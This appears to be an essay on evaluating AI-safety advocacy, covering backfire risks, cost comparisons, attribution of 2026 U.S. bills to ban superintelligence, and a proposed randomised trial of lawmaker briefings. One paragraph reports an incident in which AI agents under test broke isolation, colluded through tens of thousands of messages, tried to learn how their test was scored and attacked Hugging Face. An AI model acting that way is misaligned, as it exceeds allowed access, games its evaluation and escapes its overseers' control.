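ControlAI's plan includes no figure for expected harm. A campaign could do harm by making AI safety a partisan issue, by reducing the credibility of people who warn about AI, or by getting a bad law passed. It could also persuade a government to try to build superintelligence before its rivals do. Critics say earlier warnings had that effect on entrepreneurs.

If one party adopts a cause, the other may vote against laws that it would otherwise have supported. Some advocates think roughly four hours of training per person prevents most of this, mainly by teaching staff not to compare AI to climate change or Covid at work. Trained staff can keep a meeting civil, but they can't control which politicians take up the cause. Miotti and colleagues rely on a narrow message instead, so ControlAI campaigns only on extinction. They think the environmental movement weakened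 itself by accepting anyone who felt warmly about nature, became tied to anti-capitalist groups and ended up opposing nuclear power. A narrow message may keep out unrelated causes, but opponents can still turn it into a party issue, as happened with abortion in the US.

Campaigns can lose credibility, and that loss is hard to measure. An online critic accused ControlAI's leaders of being consistently deceptive and of conflating extinction risk with other issues. Miotti replied that ControlAI had talked about extinction consistently for years and was among the first to do so systematically in the mainstream press. Before mid-2024, ControlAI also campaigned against deepfakes. It describes that campaign as sincere and says it later dropped it to concentrate on extinction. Whoever is right, a lawmaker who comes to distrust one group may stop answering others. A wrong prediction can have the same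 effect, so a campaign that tells lawmakers to expect disaster within a few years risks the reputation of the whole field.

The harm a law could do depends on what it requires. CAIP estimated that the rules it wanted would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. A ban on superintelligence would do far more harm, because people would lose whatever benefits the technology might have brought. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year ban would lead to 120 million more deaths, nearly a third of the 400 million lives the ban is expected to save in the worked example. ControlAI replies that specialised AI could still advance medicine under a ban, which would reduce the loss by an unknown amount.

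A campaign does more harm than good when the expected increase in risk exceeds the expected reduction. The turning point is:

probability of harm = added probability of a ban × reduction in risk ÷ increase in risk if the campaign backfires

In the worked example, the campaign has a 10 per cent chance of reducing extinction risk by 5 percentage points, an expected reduction of 0.5 points. If a backfire would raise the risk by 1 point, the campaign raises expected risk overall when the chance of a backfire exceeds 50 per cent. The table gives this threshold for other values, excluding the cost of the campaign and the benefits lost under a ban.

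| Added probability of a ban | Backfire adds 0.1 points of risk | Backfire adds 1 point | Backfire adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | 50% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If ControlAI's figures are right, its campaign would be a mistake only if a backfire were likely or very damaging. But if the added probability is 0.01 per cent, a one-in-2,000 chance of raising the risk by one percentage point would cancel the whole benefit, and nobody can estimate the side effects of a political campaign that precisely. Donors who fund a long shot because the stakes are enormous therefore also have to weigh the equally large stakes of a backfire.

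Including the campaign's cost lowers the turning point further. At 0.01 per cent, the campaign saves 40,000 expected lives, but the same money would save 30,000 through an ordinary charity. The net benefit is therefore 10,000 lives, which a one-in-8,000 chance of adding one percentage point of risk would cancel.

### The same money spent on research

The formula has to change for research, because a discovery doesn't reduce extinction risk until companies use it. Suppose $150 million raises the chance of finding an effective alignment method by 0.5 percentage points, companies have a 50 per cent chance of adopting it, and adoption cuts extinction risk by 5 points. These invented figures give a million expected lives saved at $150 each. To do as well, a campaign for a ban with the same effect on risk would have to raise the chance of a ban by 0.25 percentage points. The comparison therefore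 also depends on the added probability, since ControlAI's 10 per cent is far above that threshold and 0.01 per cent is far below it.

The estimates for research are no firmer. One set of estimates for programmes that attract or train researchers ranges from fewer than 5 to 29,000 quality-adjusted years of research per $1 million. The highest figure is for a $5,200 social event at a conference. Donors who reject ControlAI's probabilities as guesswork should be equally suspicious of numbers like these.

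A comparison based on current spending is rougher but needs fewer guesses. CAIP's former research fellow estimated that about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year goes to direct advocacy. Suppose that the rest goes to research, and that each doubling of spending on an activity adds the same amount of value. Another $50 million a year would raise advocacy spending from $20 million to $70 million, or 1.8 doublings, but research spending only from $780 million to $830 million, or 0.09 of a doubling. Research would be the better use only if doubling it were worth about 20 times as much as doubling advocacy. If advocacy already gets 15 per cent of the money, the highest share the research fellow thought possible, doubling research would need to be worth only about five times as much.

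This supports the conclusion of Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities and found that communication and advocacy for putting policies into practice were neglected. But a project isn't good just because it is neglected, and the calculation with doublings leaves out the harm that funders feared. Research carries risks too, since making AI systems more reliable can help companies sell them sooner, but it is less likely to turn one political party against AI safety as a whole.

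These estimates can also go out of date within months. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), the grantmaker Claire Zabel noted that research topics go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that a group that works with one party may lose much of its expected value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. ControlAI made its estimates before the attack on Hugging Face, the British bill to ban superintelligence and the congressional elections of November 2026. A donor deciding now should ask ControlAI for new estimates, with a separate probability for each of the six barriers.

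## Checking afterwards whether the work made the difference

New estimates from ControlAI will be better than the old ones only if someone works out what the earlier spending achieved, which is difficult. In the United States, for example, bills to ban superintelligence were before both houses of Congress by the end of September 2026, after safety organisations had spent a year pressing for such action. But over the same period AI agents attacked a company, a researcher resigned with a warning that spread around the world, and voters turned against data centres. These events may also have contributed to the bills.

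### The sequence of events

- In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the 25th it was a bestseller and the subject of a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025).
- By spring 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices.
- On 16 April, a House subcommittee held a round table on AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).
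- Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.
- On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.
- Within a week of that, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic.
- On 23 and 24 September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.
- Around the start of October, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI.
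- On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. By Wiblin's count, they will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

The July attack began as a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted several of the messages, including "We should obey collective".

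Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. His post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Newton implies that it appeared on 7 September, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, date it to the 9th. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill before either date, so the post can't have prompted them, though it may have won them support.

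The House bill would halt training of any AI system that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committees and neither has become law. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should contain.

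The election changes what Congress can pass, but it is poor evidence that advocacy worked. Wiblin guesses AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans, and polls before the vote suggest it mattered less than that. If the bills advance in 2027, the change of majority will be a large part of why.

### One congressman's change of mind

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the advocates' best-known example. The newsletter thezvi reports, without quoting Casar, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced him of the risk of extinction and so prepared him to react to the attack and to Coxon's resignation.

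Casar has described the change differently. He said AI became his top issue after his first child was born in 2025, when he was up at night thinking about the child's future (Wright, 2026, *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*). On paternity leave, he sent his staff a note that set three priorities: "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction".

Both accounts can be true, since a new father on leave may well have read the book. If Casar wrote the note before September 2025, the book can't have been the reason unless he had an advance copy. If he wrote it later, his staff may remember whether he had already read it.

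He was already working on AI as an economic issue. A former union organiser, he had introduced bills to counter AI-driven pricing and to make AI companies pay for their data centres' electricity. In February 2026 he condemned the Pentagon for pressing Anthropic to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, in a statement from the Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reports that he was promoting a ban on superintelligence by 12 August, a month after the attack. The attack could therefore explain why he wanted a ban, but he cared about AI before it happened.

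Whatever persuaded Casar, his arguments reflect some older advocacy. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he argued for a new federal agency by pointing out that Altman and Amodei had signed statements comparing AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons. That description fits the one-sentence statement that CAIS published in 2023.

The book's influence on another Democrat, Brad Sherman of California, is easier to document. His office names the book in its announcement of his AI Research and Threat Assessment Act and credits Soares with helping to develop the bill. The announcement was online by June 2026, before the attack. But Sherman's office thought a pause in AI development was unlikely, and the bill's title mentions research, not a ban.

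Soares also told Matt Stieb of *Intelligencer*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. But one Tuesday that autumn, he said, he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington and about six came through the room, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. He thought it was the first time they had asked.

Soares has a book to promote, but his account doesn't make the book look effective. If these members were asking basic questions a year after publication, neither the book nor anyone's briefing had had much effect on them. But they went to Soares when they did want answers. His earlier work probably helped make him the person they asked, though it may not have prompted their questions.

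### Four explanations

Advocates could claim to have caused the shift in Congress, and Sherman's bill shows that they had some effect before July. But their campaign didn't seem to gain momentum in the months after the book came out. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Soares, was online by April 2026, and its introduction took for granted that the public had moved on. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that the chances of passing any AI bill that year were shrinking, partly because many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election. Lawmakers may have been growing more worried without saying so, but an evaluator can't assume this.

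The incidents fit the timing better. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. All three warned that AI companies were neglecting safety or that the world was in danger, so the content of the warning can't explain most of the difference. But the attack wasn't the only change since February. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague at Anthropic, had also publicly put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. A post can also spread mainly because it is already spreading, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. In that case, we can learn little from its reach about why people were ready to listen.

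Deciding what counts as an "incident" also takes judgement. The attack was a failure at an AI company, but Coxon's resignation was a warning, written to persuade. If safety organisations had influenced his views, they would deserve some of the credit. The April round table is hard to classify too. Its members talked about destruction three months before the attack, but many of them were reacting to Anthropic's claims about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model.

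Anger over jobs and data centres had been building separately. Lichtenberg cites three groups of pollsters and analysts who found that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. Casar told Semafor in August that local protests against data centres were "tremors of a bigger political earthquake". In an interview covered by Common Dreams in September, he described ordinary people as "pissed". This anger helps to explain why politicians thought they could win votes by regulating AI. It explains the ban on superintelligence less well, because Sanders was campaigning separately with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a halt to data centres, as The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports.

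The remaining possibility is that advocacy mattered by preparing people before the incidents. When senators held their hearing on rogue AI, they could call the president of METR and the head of Apollo Research. A viewer quoted by thezvi said that most of the senators understood terms such as misalignment, and that one asked whether to outlaw AI systems that improve themselves. Organisations also used the incidents to support further demands. In November, four groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new models, and Common Dreams reports that their complaint relied on both the loss-of-control incidents and the insiders' warnings.

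Suppose the chance that an office supports a ban is as follows:

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Not briefed | 1% | 6% |
| Briefed | 2% | 15% |

An evaluator who measures the effect of briefings before the incident finds 1 percentage point, and one who measures it afterwards finds 9. Support among briefed offices rises by 14 points in all. The rise would have been 9 points smaller without the briefing and 13 points smaller without the incident, so the two contributions add up to 22 points, more than the total rise. Advocates could truthfully say that most of the rise depended on the briefing, and others could truthfully say that most of it depended on the incident.

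These numbers are invented. Preparation is also a convenient explanation for any organisation with no results to show. CAIP could have claimed in 2025 that it was preparing Congress for a disaster, and nobody could have proved it wrong. Such a claim can be tested only if the organisation says in advance which offices it has prepared and what they will do differently.

The incidents best explain when Congress acted in 2026. Earlier advocacy probably influenced which experts lawmakers consulted, and perhaps the choice of a ban. Nothing published so far shows how many lawmakers would have acted without the advocacy.

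### Evidence that would tell them apart

ControlAI knows which offices it had briefed before the attack. An evaluator could compare them with the others, using public statements and bills, and look for a different pattern under each explanation:

| Main cause | What the evaluator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Advocacy | Briefed offices were already ahead of the others before July |
| Incidents | No gap before July, then a similar rise in all offices |
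| Jobs and data centres | The largest rises where layoffs or data centres were a local issue, whether or not anyone had briefed the office |
| Advocacy as preparation | Little gap before July, then a larger rise in briefed offices |

One small check, comparing a letter's signatories with the offices ControlAI had briefed, would take an afternoon. In August, Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez sent a letter calling for hearings with the heads of AI companies, and Casar's office lists 17 other signatories. ControlAI had briefed about 17 per cent of congressional offices by the spring, so around three of the 19 should be on its list by chance alone. If ten are, the briefings may have helped, though ControlAI may also have approached the members most likely to sign anyway.

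An organisation could also record the date of every unsolicited meeting request, to see whether requests began to rise after the book, after the attack or only after Coxon's post. Soares's story suggests they rose only after the post, but it is his recollection of a single Tuesday.

### A procedure for evaluators

An organisation should write down what it will measure before the work starts, and give the document to someone outside the organisation who can publish it. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure happened to improve. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to improve by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. In the week of AP's December report, Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, launched a campaign costing more than $1 million, and it still has time to say what result would count as failure.

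The measures should be ranked by how close they are to a change in what AI companies do. The American campaign had reached the third row of this table by December 2026:

| Measure | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Meetings held | 18 members and more than 90 offices for ControlAI by the spring |
| Public requests by lawmakers | 19 names on the letter calling for hearings |
| Bills introduced | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 |
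| Bills passed by a committee | Neither |
| Laws passed | Neither |
| Laws enforced against a company | Neither |

The most useful outcome for an evaluation to measure is usually the most valuable one that happens often enough to be counted, which in Congress is members publicly supporting a bill. Meetings are easy to attribute to the organisation that arranged them, but they achieve little in themselves. An enforced law is worth far more, but it is hard to attribute to one organisation because hundreds of people will have contributed to it.

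Organisations should record their failures alongside their successes, including refused meetings, offices that stopped replying and supporters who later withdrew. People repeat Casar's story because he acted, but to judge the book's effect, an evaluator also needs to know how many members read it and did nothing, and how many it put off. Someone other than the adviser who held the meeting should keep the record, since few people like writing down their own failures.

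Evaluators should also ask recipients what changed their minds. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, attended the April round table, where AP recorded her concerns about AI in the war with Iran, its energy use and the climate. By late September she was one of the lawmakers introducing the House bill to ban superintelligence. An interviewer could ask her what happened in between, but should not name any organisation, because a politician who hears the name ControlAI will probably give it some credit out of politeness. Asking both before and after a briefing would be better still, since people tend to reconstruct their reasons later. Casar's case shows why the answers need checking against dated notes, emails and drafts.

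### A trial in the next Congress

None of these steps creates a proper comparison group. An organisation can create one with little extra effort, because it can't brief everyone at once and can choose at random whom to brief first. The new Congress is a good opportunity to do this because the Sanders and Casar bills lapse when the old one ends in January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and every member will have to decide again whether to cosponsor.

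Suppose the organisation leaves out 90 of the 535 members of Congress because it has already briefed their offices, and another 45, all leaders and committee chairs, because it doesn't want to leave to chance whether they are briefed. It divides the other 400 at random into two groups of 200, with the same mix of parties in each. From January to April it offers briefings only to the first group. At the end of April it counts how many members of each group have publicly sponsored any bill on a list it fixed in January. It then starts briefing the second group. It can't use signatures on its own statement as the outcome, because nobody in the second group would have had the chance to sign.

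If 10 per cent of the second group sponsor a bill, the smallest effect the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about 10 percentage points:

2.8 × √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 200] = 0.099

That applies to the whole first group, including members who refuse a meeting, who must still be counted because those who accept are probably more interested already. If 60 per cent accept, a briefing has to win over about 17 in every 100 who attend before the trial is likely to detect an effect. The experiments on other subjects suggest the number would be between zero and five, or 12 at best, so this trial would probably miss a real but modest effect.

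The trial would still be worth running. If the rate were 10 per cent in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points either way, which would rule out an effect of more than about 10 points per accepted briefing. ControlAI's employee in Canada briefed about 15 lawmakers a month. At that rate, two advisers could hold 120 meetings in four months, at a cost of roughly $110,000 at CAIP's rate of pay.

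Smaller effects need more lawmakers than Congress has:

| Offices in the trial, half of them offered a briefing | Smallest detectable rise from 10% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 15 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,400 | 5 points |
| 7,300 | 2 points |

The last row is roughly the number of state legislative offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed. A trial needs about 3,500 offices to detect a briefing that wins over 5 in every 100 people who attend, if 60 per cent of those invited accept. It would cost just under $1 million in staff time, about 2 per cent of the $50 million a year that ControlAI wants. State legislators can pass safety laws, though they can't ban superintelligence worldwide. The results would give donors a much better starting point than intuition.

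Lawmakers also talk to each other. Soares planned to meet one representative and saw about six, and in a trial some of the others might have been in the comparison group. To limit this problem, the organisation could randomly assign groups of members who work closely together instead of individuals, but this would make the trial less sensitive. With groups of five whose members have slightly similar views (a correlation of 0.1), 400 offices give about as much information as 286 assigned individually, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 10 to 12 points.

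Another incident could happen before April. It would affect both groups, so the comparison would still be valid, and a wider gap between them afterwards would be the best evidence yet that preparation matters. But the organisation would then badly want to brief everyone, and members of the second group would start asking for meetings. It should agree in January to meet anyone who asks, while still counting them in their original group, and to approach nobody else in the second group until the four months are over.
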